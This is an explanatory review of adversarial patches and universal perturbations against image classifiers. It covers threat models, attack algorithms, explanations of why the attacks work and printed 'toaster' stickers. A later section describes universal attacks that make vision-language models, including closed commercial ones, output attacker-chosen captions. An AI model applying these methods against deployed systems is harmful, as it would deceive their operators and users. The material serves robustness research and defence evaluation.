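# Adversarial patches and universal adversarial perturbations: how the attacks work and how defences have fared

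## The two attacks and how robustness to them is measured

Adversarial patches and universal adversarial perturbations are two kinds of attack on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An adversarial patch is a confined region of the image, often a printed sticker in the scene, whose pixels the attacker can set to any value to cause a wrong prediction. A universal perturbation is a single small change to the whole image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that alters the prediction on most images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for the leading networks of the time. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) then presented a printable sticker. In both attacks, the attacker can compute a pattern once and reuse it on pictures taken later.

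### How an attacker finds a wrong answer

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), ranging from 0 to 255 or rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The network computes a score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the loss, a quantity that is large when the correct class receives a low probability.

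Most of the results in this field come from two collections of labelled photographs. The competition version of ImageNet, documented in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of dog), about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers commonly resize these to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes each image a list of 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 images for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

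An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked another label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value valid. The resulting changes were hard to see, yet they made a well-known ImageNet network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on the 0-to-1 scale) reduced the accuracy of simple networks to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly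 readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

There are two standard ways to measure how small a change to an image is. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value. An L-infinity limit of 10 therefore lets the attacker change all 150,528 pixel values at once, as long as none changes by more than 10.

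An attacker who knows the network's parameters can find the right direction with calculus. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: it holds the images fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

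x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and ε the L-infinity limit. Every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

They also proposed an explanation for why such a crude step works. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction that helps the attack shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. If the weights are equal in size, changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by one level out of 255 moves the score as much as changing about 590 of them from zero to full brightness. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the attack to succeed. With an ε of 0.1, the attack made one of their networks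 misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images that they had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

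with a small step size α. The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point that the rules allow. Under an L-infinity limit this only means clipping: any pixel value that has drifted more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of its range. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the correct one.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient methods seldom miss a much more damaging change. The evidence is good but not proof, and they acknowledged that isolated, more damaging changes could exist that the search never reaches. When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been poor, and a defender can't tell which from the result alone.

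### The two threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, makes a precise threat model one of its basic requirements.

For universal perturbations Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the definition that later work uses. Let k(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x. A perturbation v is universal if it meets two conditions:

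1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from natural images

The first condition caps the size of v at ξ in the chosen norm. The second requires that adding v change the predicted label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. In the ImageNet experiments, ξ was 10 for the L-infinity norm and 2,000 for the L2 norm. The images' average norms were about 250 and 50,000, so the cap was about 4% of the average in both cases.

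The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. It counts these changes whether or not the original label was right, so accuracy under attack can't be worked out from a paper that reports only the fooling rate. If a classifier is right on 75% of images and a perturbation has a fooling rate of 80%, accuracy under attack could in principle be anything from 0 to 45%, because some of the changed labels may have been wrong before and right afterwards.

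The patch threat model limits the area of the change and leaves its strength free. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the set of images that the attacker can produce from x as

{ r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ any image }

where r is a grid of zeros and ones with the zeros marking the patch, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and R is the set of regions that the attacker may choose from. Outside the patch the picture stays exactly as it was. Inside, the attacker overwrites everything. In the usual version R holds every position of one square of a given size.

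A 32 by 32 square covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image (1,024 of 50,176 pixels) and can be placed in 37,249 positions. This remains a normal test setting. *MRCert* (2026), for example, uses squares of 16 and 32 pixels a side on images of that size. *CertMask* (2025) tests squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, where the images are so small that the squares are only two and five pixels a side.

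Neither threat model contains the other. A patch that turns black pixels white has an L-infinity norm of 255, and a 32 by 32 patch can reach an L2 norm of about 14,000, both far above the universal attacker's limits. The universal attacker can change the 98% of the image that the patch attacker cannot. A defence against faint changes across the whole image therefore gives no assurance against strong changes in one place, and vice versa.

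What the attacker knows about the model is separate from how the attacker may alter the image. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and the survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) describes two alternatives. The attacker can send the model many queries and work from the answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Attacks often do transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues found when adversarial examples made for one network frequently fooled another with different layers or different training images. An attacker may also have partial knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the architecture, the weights, the training data and the defence's random choices among the things a defender might disclose or withhold. It argues that a credible threat model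 should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm and send queries.

The most important attacker to test a defence against is an adaptive one, who knows the defence in full and optimises against it. An attacker with white-box access is not necessarily adaptive. They may know every parameter of the classifier but optimise a patch against the classifier alone, then run that patch through the defence. Such a test is nominally white-box, but it gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

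### One image or all images

Attacks differ in where they act and in whether the attacker makes the change for one picture or for all of them. These distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations.

| | Made for one image | Made for all images |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole image** | Fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent | Universal perturbation |
| **Confined region** | One-pixel attack, single-image patch | Reusable printed patch |

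Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested both kinds of local attack in *LaVAN*. Their single-image patches were 42 by 42 pixels on a 299 by 299 picture, again about 2% of the area, and sat near a corner, away from the main object. When pixel values could leave the valid range, which makes the attack easier, 79% of attempts produced the chosen wrong label with at least 90% confidence. Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel restored the original label, and the patches also failed on other pictures. Karmon and colleagues then optimised patches over many images and positions. With valid pixel values, those patches made the chosen label the top prediction in 74% of trials on new images.

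Attacks that can be reused across images need to alter more of the picture than attacks tailored to a single image. Karmon and colleagues report that the sticker of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the picture to work in about 90% of the conditions tested. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel (0.1% of the picture), chosen separately for each image. Some attacks fall between these two types. For example, the patterned spectacle frames that defeated face recognition before 2017 were made for one wearer's face.

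The word "patch" covers two kinds of attack. Brown and colleagues' sticker is one fixed pattern for every scene. *PatchCleanser* assumes a stronger attacker, who can design a new patch, in a new position, for each image. A defence that withstands this attacker also withstands the fixed sticker, if the sticker is no larger than the patches that attacker may use.

The same holds for perturbations, and the reason lies in the order of two phrases. An image-specific attack succeeds if *for each image there is* an allowed change that fools the classifier. A universal attack needs more: *there is one* allowed change that fools it *on most images*. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) put this into a chain of inequalities in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. For any set S of allowed changes that includes making no change at all,

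average loss on clean images ≤ universal risk ≤ image-specific risk

The universal risk is the highest average loss that any single member of S can cause across all images. The image-specific risk is the average of the highest losses that members of S can cause on each image separately. The universal attacker can always choose to change nothing, which gives the left-hand inequality. The image-specific attacker can always use the best universal perturbation on every image, so it does at least as well, which gives the right-hand inequality.

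A classifier can be quite robust to universal attacks and have no robustness to image-specific ones. Suppose there are ten images and ten allowed perturbations, and each perturbation fools the classifier on exactly one image, a different one each time. An image-specific attacker can choose the perturbation that works for each image, and so succeeds on all ten. A universal attacker has to use the same perturbation on every image, and so succeeds on only one.

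Mummadi and colleagues trained two networks to label every pixel of street scenes, one on perturbations made for single images and the other on perturbations shared among several. The smallest universal perturbation they could find that imposed a false scene had an L-infinity norm of 62.5 for the first network and 111.7 for the second. For image-specific perturbations, the figures were 11 and 5.9, so each network was the more robust of the two to the kind of perturbation it had been trained on. Training on shared perturbations did little to protect against image-specific ones. Their explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can erase real edges in a picture, whereas a universal one, made without access to the picture, can only add structure.

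Robustness to image-specific perturbations implies robustness to universal ones only when both are held to the same limits, and experiments do not always do this. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that universal perturbations are often larger than image-specific ones, so image-specific defences on ImageNet deal with smaller changes. A network that resists every image-specific change of size 4 may well be fooled by a universal one of size 10.

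Universal robustness is the weaker property, but Xu and Singh (2024) argue in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that many real attackers cannot compute a new perturbation for each input as it arrives, so defending against input-specific perturbations is needlessly conservative and reduces accuracy. They concede that the weaker threat model gives a false sense of security wherever image-specific attacks are feasible. Their argument is reasonable for a camera on a moving car, but not for a website that accepts uploaded pictures, where the attacker has the image and can take as long as they like to perturb it.

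### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. A defender would also like to know the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. Nobody can find this by trying every attack, because a 32 by 32 colour patch can take about 10 to the power 7,398 forms in each of 37,249 positions. Researchers therefore use two measurable quantities instead.

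Empirical robust accuracy is accuracy under the particular attacks that someone tried. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical argument shows that the label is correct under every attack in the threat model. (How such arguments work is a matter for the sections on certified defences.)

Suppose a defended classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 test images without an attack. For 60 of those 90, no allowed patch can change the answer, while each of the other 30 is vulnerable to at least one patch. If an attack finds a working patch for only 20 of the 30, the empirical robust accuracy is 70%, because the 10 vulnerable images it missed are counted as robust. A valid certification procedure cannot approve any of the 30 vulnerable images, but it may be too coarse to prove that all 60 others are safe. If it approves 45, the certified robust accuracy is 45%. The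 true robust accuracy, 60%, lies between the two estimates, and better attacks or proofs can only narrow the gap.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests a masking defence on German road signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With one network, the defence certified 53.5% of the images and kept 80.9% accuracy under an actual patch attack. With another, the figures were 60.0% and 85.7%. The gaps are wide partly because the patches targeted the undefended classifier. An adaptive attacker would probably have lowered the accuracy under attack, though never below the certified figures.

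Accuracy measured under a weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) tested several networks against universal perturbations under a range of attack settings. Networks trained with two of the established methods held up under some settings, but their accuracy fell to 25% or less under the most effective attack setting. An evaluation that used only the weaker settings would have reported a much higher number. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends adaptive attacks with access to the complete defence, and treats even their results as upper bounds.

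A low certified accuracy means that the verifier could prove little about the network, not that attacks would usually succeed. Xu and Singh examined a CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations. Its clean accuracy was 94.91%, but its certified accuracy under universal perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255 was only 1.51%. The verifier processed five images at a time and does not find every true guarantee, so this result does not show that an attacker could make the network fail on 98% of images.

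A later attack may lower any empirical figure, whereas a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, an advantage that *PatchDEMUX* (2025) claims for certified patch defences in general. This coverage is limited to the threat model, so a proof for one square of 2% does not cover a square of 3% or two squares. Certified recovery guarantees that the defended model still returns the correct label, while certified detection guarantees only that a harmful attack raises an alert, so their percentages are not comparable.

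## One pattern that fools a classifier on most images

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. To change an image's label, an attacker has to move the image across a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that moves most images across a boundary, and they built it from many small perturbations made for individual images.

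### Building the pattern

The attacker needs a classifier k, a sample of images x₁ to xₘ, a size limit ξ and a target fooling rate. The images need no correct labels, because the algorithm only compares the classifier's label before and after the change. The pattern v starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the sample:

1. Add v to image xᵢ. If the classifier's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
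2. If not, find the shortest extra push r (in the L2 norm) that makes k(xᵢ + v + r) differ from k(xᵢ).
3. Add r to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the limit.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole sample. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the sample again.

Step 2 is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, an approximate method that treats the nearest boundary as flat, steps straight towards it, and repeats until the label changes.

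An invented example with only two pixel values shows one pass. The pattern's values are v₁ and v₂, the L-infinity limit is 3, and the target fooling rate is 75%.

| Image | Label changes once | Shortest extra push | Pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v₁ reaches 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | v₁ + v₂ reaches 4 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| C | v₂ reaches 1 | none needed | (3, 1) |
| D | v₁ + v₂ reaches 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 1.5), clipped to (3, 1.5) |

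When the attacker reaches image B, the pattern is (2, 0) and the sum is 2 short of the boundary. B's boundary is a diagonal line and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, so the attacker pushes both values equally. Image C needs no push because the pushes for A and B have already changed its label. The push for image D takes v₁ over the limit, so clipping removes part of it and D keeps its label. Three of the four labels have changed, so the attacker stops. If the target were higher, the attacker would make further passes, each halving D's remaining distance to its boundary. In a larger sample, a push for one image can also return another to its original label, so the fooling rate may not rise at every step.

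### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. With an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the patterns changed the predicted label of 93.7% of validation images on VGG-F, 93.3% on CaffeNet, 84.0% on ResNet-152, 78.9% on GoogLeNet, 78.3% on VGG-16 and 77.8% on VGG-19. The rates on the images used to build the patterns were within two percentage points of these, so the patterns worked about as well on new images. Even a pattern built from only 500 images, which left out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images on GoogLeNet.

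A network has many such patterns. Processing the images in a different order produced a different pattern each time, and five patterns for GoogLeNet were almost perpendicular to one another, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two. Training a network to resist a few known patterns therefore leaves it vulnerable to others. Fine-tuning VGG-F in this way reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed pattern only to 76.2%.

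The patterns also fooled networks other than the ones they were computed for. Those computed for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of at least 53.6% on each of the other five networks, and 73.5% on the closely related VGG-16. Across all pairs of different networks, the rate ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. A pattern's fooling rate on its own network did not reliably predict its rate on others. VGG-F's pattern had the highest rate on its own network, but only 42% to 48% on every other network except CaffeNet.

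Some wrong labels were much more common than others. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. The algorithm doesn't target any particular wrong label, so these dominant labels come from the network. The researchers guessed that such labels occupy unusually large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

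### The geometric explanation

The shortest push from an image to its nearest boundary is perpendicular to that boundary, in a direction called the normal. If a classifier has two classes and one flat boundary, the normals for all images are parallel. A deep network has many curved boundaries, so the normals could in principle point in unrelated directions.

If the normals to the decision boundary near different images had nothing in common, a universal perturbation could do no better than random noise. In theory, the random noise needed to change an image's label is about √d times as long as the shortest push that changes it, where d is the number of pixel values. For most ImageNet images, that noise has an L2 norm of about 20,000, which implies a shortest push of about 50. The universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000, about 40 times that of a push made for one image but only a tenth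 that of random noise with the same effect, so the normals must have something in common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normal to CaffeNet's decision boundary near each of many validation images, scaled every normal to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. They then took the matrix's singular value decomposition, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the columns each accounts for. A few directions accounted for a large share, while a matrix of random columns showed no such concentration. Most normals therefore lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

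If the subspace makes universal perturbations possible, even a random direction in it should fool the network unusually often. A random vector of norm 2,000 in the span of the first 100 directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that had not been used in the decomposition, which makes this a good test of whether the subspace is common to images in general. A random vector of the same norm from the full space changed 10%, and the algorithm's pattern changed 85%. Evidently, being in the subspace explains only part of the attack's success, and the rest comes from the choice of direction within it.

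The experiment shows that the normals are related but doesn't explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the same group later found directions, shared by many images, along which the boundary can be strongly curved. An attacker who moves sideways can reach a boundary that bends round towards the image, but not a flat one. The group found that a curved model of the boundary explained universal perturbations better than a flat one.

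### The pattern as a feature

A later explanation concerns what the network detects in the pattern. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran VGG-19 on an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, getting 1,000 class scores each time. They measured how closely the scores for the sum followed the scores for each part using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

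They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the network's scores for the sum of the two images had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with its scores for the other, and it gave the sum the label of the first. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those 445, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

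Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to a photograph. The network's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the photograph alone, although a person would see little besides the photograph. They concluded that the pattern contains features of its own and that the image behaves like noise added to it. When they instead used perturbations made for a single image, the photograph's scores still dominated, and the perturbation by itself had little effect on the scores.

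*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), a later review by the same group, attributes the faint pattern's dominance to frequency. Deep networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail that people barely notice.

If images act only as noise to the pattern, an attacker should be able to build the pattern from almost any images. Zhang and colleagues built targeted patterns from ImageNet and from three other photograph collections. With each of the four, GoogLeNet gave the chosen label to between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the content of the images does matter somewhat.

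Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested the idea in other ways, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They cut random 80 by 80 pixel squares out of targeted universal perturbations and tried each square alone. The squares that worked best were those in which a person could most easily recognise the target class, such as a square showing a bird's head. They also shifted whole perturbations horizontally and vertically. Image-specific perturbations fell to chance-level success (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect.

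Their last test measured how much a network can learn about the classes from perturbations alone. They took each training image, picked a class at random, added a perturbation aimed at that class and relabelled the image with it. The new labels are meaningless to a person, since only the perturbations connect them to the images. A network trained on image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but one trained on universal perturbations classified only 23.2% correctly. Sharing each perturbation among just 16 images cut accuracy to 34.3%. Universal perturbations do contain features that help to tell the classes apart, but to a much lesser extent than image-specific ones.

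Some of this evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations. For example, a pattern may survive being shifted simply because it is universal. It has to work on shifted photographs too, since they are still photographs, and a network that largely ignores shifts will respond in much the same way if the pattern moves instead. Park and colleagues sketch an argument along these lines. The success with other photograph collections is also ambiguous, because street scenes and holiday pictures may well have normals in the same subspace as ImageNet pictures.

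The correlation test and the recognisable squares support the feature explanation more than the geometric one, since a shared subspace gives no reason to expect either. The 38% result is the best evidence for the geometric explanation. A random mixture of 100 directions is unlikely to depict a bird or a sea lion, but it still fooled the network almost four times as often as random noise.

The two explanations are probably compatible, since shared normals explain why a common direction exists and features explain what the strongest directions contain. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) connects them through a finding by Jetley and colleagues that the directions in image space a network relies on for its accuracy are also the ones that make it vulnerable. The feature explanation has the strongest support for targeted patterns, because Zhang and colleagues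 found that untargeted patterns, the kind the original algorithm makes, dominated the image less clearly.

### Training the pattern with gradients

The original algorithm is slow because it handles one image at a time and solves a small optimisation problem for each. Most later attacks train the pattern in the way that engineers train a network's parameters, on small random batches of images:

v ← Π( v + α · sign( (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ᵥ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ) )

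This is projected gradient descent, except that the attacker adds the same v to all B images in the batch and averages their gradients, so the update favours changes that help the attack on many images. *CIVA* (2026) describes this procedure for attacking agents that choose their actions from camera images. The attacker trains the pattern on recorded frames, then adds it to every new frame.

The choice of loss matters, because an image whose label has already changed can go on influencing the pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimised

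max( s_correct − s_wrong, −κ )

where s_correct is the score of the correct class, s_wrong is the highest score of any other class, and κ is a fixed margin. Once a wrong class leads by κ, the image has no further effect on the pattern, and the remaining images determine the updates. With 1,000 batches of 32 images, this method beat the original algorithm on every network in the comparison below. The figures are fooling rates in per cent.

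| Network | One image at a time | Batches from ImageNet | Batches from COCO | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 63.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 90.1 | 79.9 | 37.3 |

COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes that were not used to train these networks. The COCO column gives the average success rate of eight patterns, each aimed at one label, with any change of label counted as a success.

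Gradient training also needs few images when the attacker has white-box access. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares attacks built from only 500 images on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. The original algorithm reached a fooling rate of 48.7% and the new method 96.1%. Transfer to a very different network remains much harder. On ResNet-152, the same patterns had fooling rates of 14.3% and 33.9%.

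Transfer is harder still if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. A pattern that Zhang and colleagues trained on VGG-19 to produce the label "sea lion" changed the labels of 35.4% of images on ResNet-152, but only 0.01% were labelled "sea lion". On VGG-16, which has nearly the same design as VGG-19, 44.5% were labelled "sea lion".

### Patterns made without data, and patterns for chosen classes

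An attacker may have a copy of a network but none of its training images. The earliest data-free attack, Fast Feature Fool, looks for a pattern that makes the network's internal activations as large as possible at every layer, on the theory that excessive activation spoils the features the network extracts from the image. The last column of the table above comes from a refinement of this attack. Another method creates substitute images. The attacker starts from noise, changes it until the network confidently assigns it to some class, repeats this for other classes, and trains the pattern on the results. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* reports a fooling rate of 72.8% on VGG-19 for this method, well below the 91.6% for patterns trained on unrelated photographs.

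Data-free attacks have improved since. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) compares against an existing data-free attack that had a fooling rate of 96.7% on AlexNet. The same pattern reached 72.3% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on ResNet-152. Keeping the training images secret therefore gives little protection once the network is public.

A pattern that makes a classifier fail on nearly everything would soon attract attention, so Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, tried to confine the errors to chosen classes. When they trained a pattern only on images of five chosen classes from a data set of 100, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those classes but also by 54 on the others. They then drew half of each training batch from the chosen classes and half from the rest, with one loss that rewards errors on the first half and another that penalises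 them on the second.

The result was only partly selective. With an L-infinity limit of 15, a pattern aimed at three classes of aircraft reduced ResNet-152's accuracy on them from 86.0% to 7.3%, but accuracy on all other classes also fell, from 78.3% to 62.2%. An operator who monitors accuracy would notice that 16-point loss. Some groups of classes were much harder to single out. For space objects on VGG-16, accuracy fell by 20.0 points on the chosen classes and 18.5 points on the others.

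### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The networks in these experiments follow convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, which scan the image with small filters. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and let each square draw information from all the others through a mechanism called attention. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that several recent studies found limits to how well patterns designed for convolutional networks work on vision transformers.

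Transformers are not immune, however. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) searched for a universal perturbation without gradients. Their method keeps a population of candidate patterns and scores each by the errors it causes, minus a penalty for excessive size. It then combines the better candidates and alters some of their values at random. After 64 rounds, the perturbation reduced the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. Accuracy fell further for ResNet-50 (from 76.1% to 30.9%) and GoogLeNet (from 69.8% to 40.6%).

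The transformer lost the least accuracy, but this is weak evidence that its design is safer, because the search was short and did not use gradients. Wang and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation differently from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 2016 results.

Attacks on newer systems are still getting stronger. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) presents an attack on models that trace an object's outline through a video. The attack does about as much damage with an L-infinity limit of 4 as the previous best did with a limit of 10.

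Vision-language models take an image, often with a written question, and produce text. A universal attack on such a model can aim to spoil the answer or to make the model produce text the attacker chose. *VisInject* (2026) scores these two outcomes separately, across 6,615 pairs of responses. The distinction resembles the one between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers, where targeted attacks transferred far less well. A high rate of spoiled answers does not show that the attacker can control what the model writes.

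An attacker with full access to a model can control its output. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP, a 2022 image-captioning model, by altering 7 of the 577 squares into which the model divides an image, about 1.2% of the picture. Parekh optimised the altered squares on 20 photographs, and on new ones the model produced the chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time, including captions with offensive words. The test sets had only 50 images each. Because the attack doesn't limit how strongly the squares are altered, it is closer to a universal patch than to a faint perturbation. A version that spread the changes more thinly had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar success.

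Commercial models are harder targets because attacks on them have to be black-box and usually rely on transfer from open models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) trains one perturbation to steer any image towards a chosen target. On new images, the attack's success rate was higher than that of the strongest earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. Universal targeted attacks can therefore work on closed models, although newer models have since replaced these two.

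It is less clear what limits transfer between vision-language models. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a pattern made for one model on three others and found that it carried over well. It carried over less well to images from a different collection, which seems at odds with the earlier finding that the choice of photographs makes little difference. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer remains limited in some settings, particularly when the perturbation has to be very small. An attacker without access to the model may therefore have to make the pattern more visible for it to work.

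## How an adversarial patch is made and used in the physical world

An attacker using a universal perturbation normally has to alter the picture after the camera has taken it and before the classifier reads it, which requires access to the system. A printed patch only has to be somewhere in the scene. But the attacker no longer controls the picture, so the patch may appear anywhere in the frame, at any size, tilted, and against a background the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by training the patch on random examples of these conditions.

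### Training a patch

Their objective is

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, x a random training photograph, l a random position, and t a random rotation and change of size. The operation A applies t to the patch p and pastes the result over x at l, replacing what was there. E is the average over these random choices. The attacker therefore looks for the patch that gives ŷ the highest average log-probability.

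Researchers call this kind of averaging "expectation over transformation". Athalye and colleagues had used it shortly before to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassified from different angles, including a turtle classified as a rifle. Brown and colleagues also averaged over photographs so that the patch would work against any background.

If the chosen label is "toaster", one training step goes as follows:

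1. Draw a batch of photographs, and for each one a position, an angle and a size.
2. Rotate and resize a copy of the patch for each photograph and paste it in.
3. Run the network on the resulting pictures and average the log-probability of "toaster".
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the patch's pixel values.
5. Change the patch slightly in the direction that raises the average.

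Step 4 is possible because rotating, resizing and pasting the patch are simple arithmetic. Each pixel of the finished picture is either an untouched pixel of the photograph or a weighted average of a few patch pixels, so the gradient passes back through these operations to the patch.

Taking the logarithm also makes training concentrate on the views in which the patch still fails, which favours a patch that works fairly well everywhere over one that works perfectly in a few positions. Suppose three pasted copies of the patch give "toaster" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Raising 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the sum of the logarithms, while raising 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.02.

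### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues trained "toaster" patches on five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In one white-box attack they trained and tested a single patch on all five networks, and in another they used only one network for both. For the black-box attack they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. They tested each patch at each size by pasting it at random positions into 400 random test images, enough to estimate the success rate to within about five percentage points.

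As a control, the researchers pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. A classifier can correctly label an image "toaster" if it contains a large one, so the attack is only interesting if the patch works better than the photograph. The patches worked far better, and they kept much of their effect when the researchers disguised them by keeping the colours close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting the patch into the shape of a peace sign.

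The researchers then printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, its classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch.

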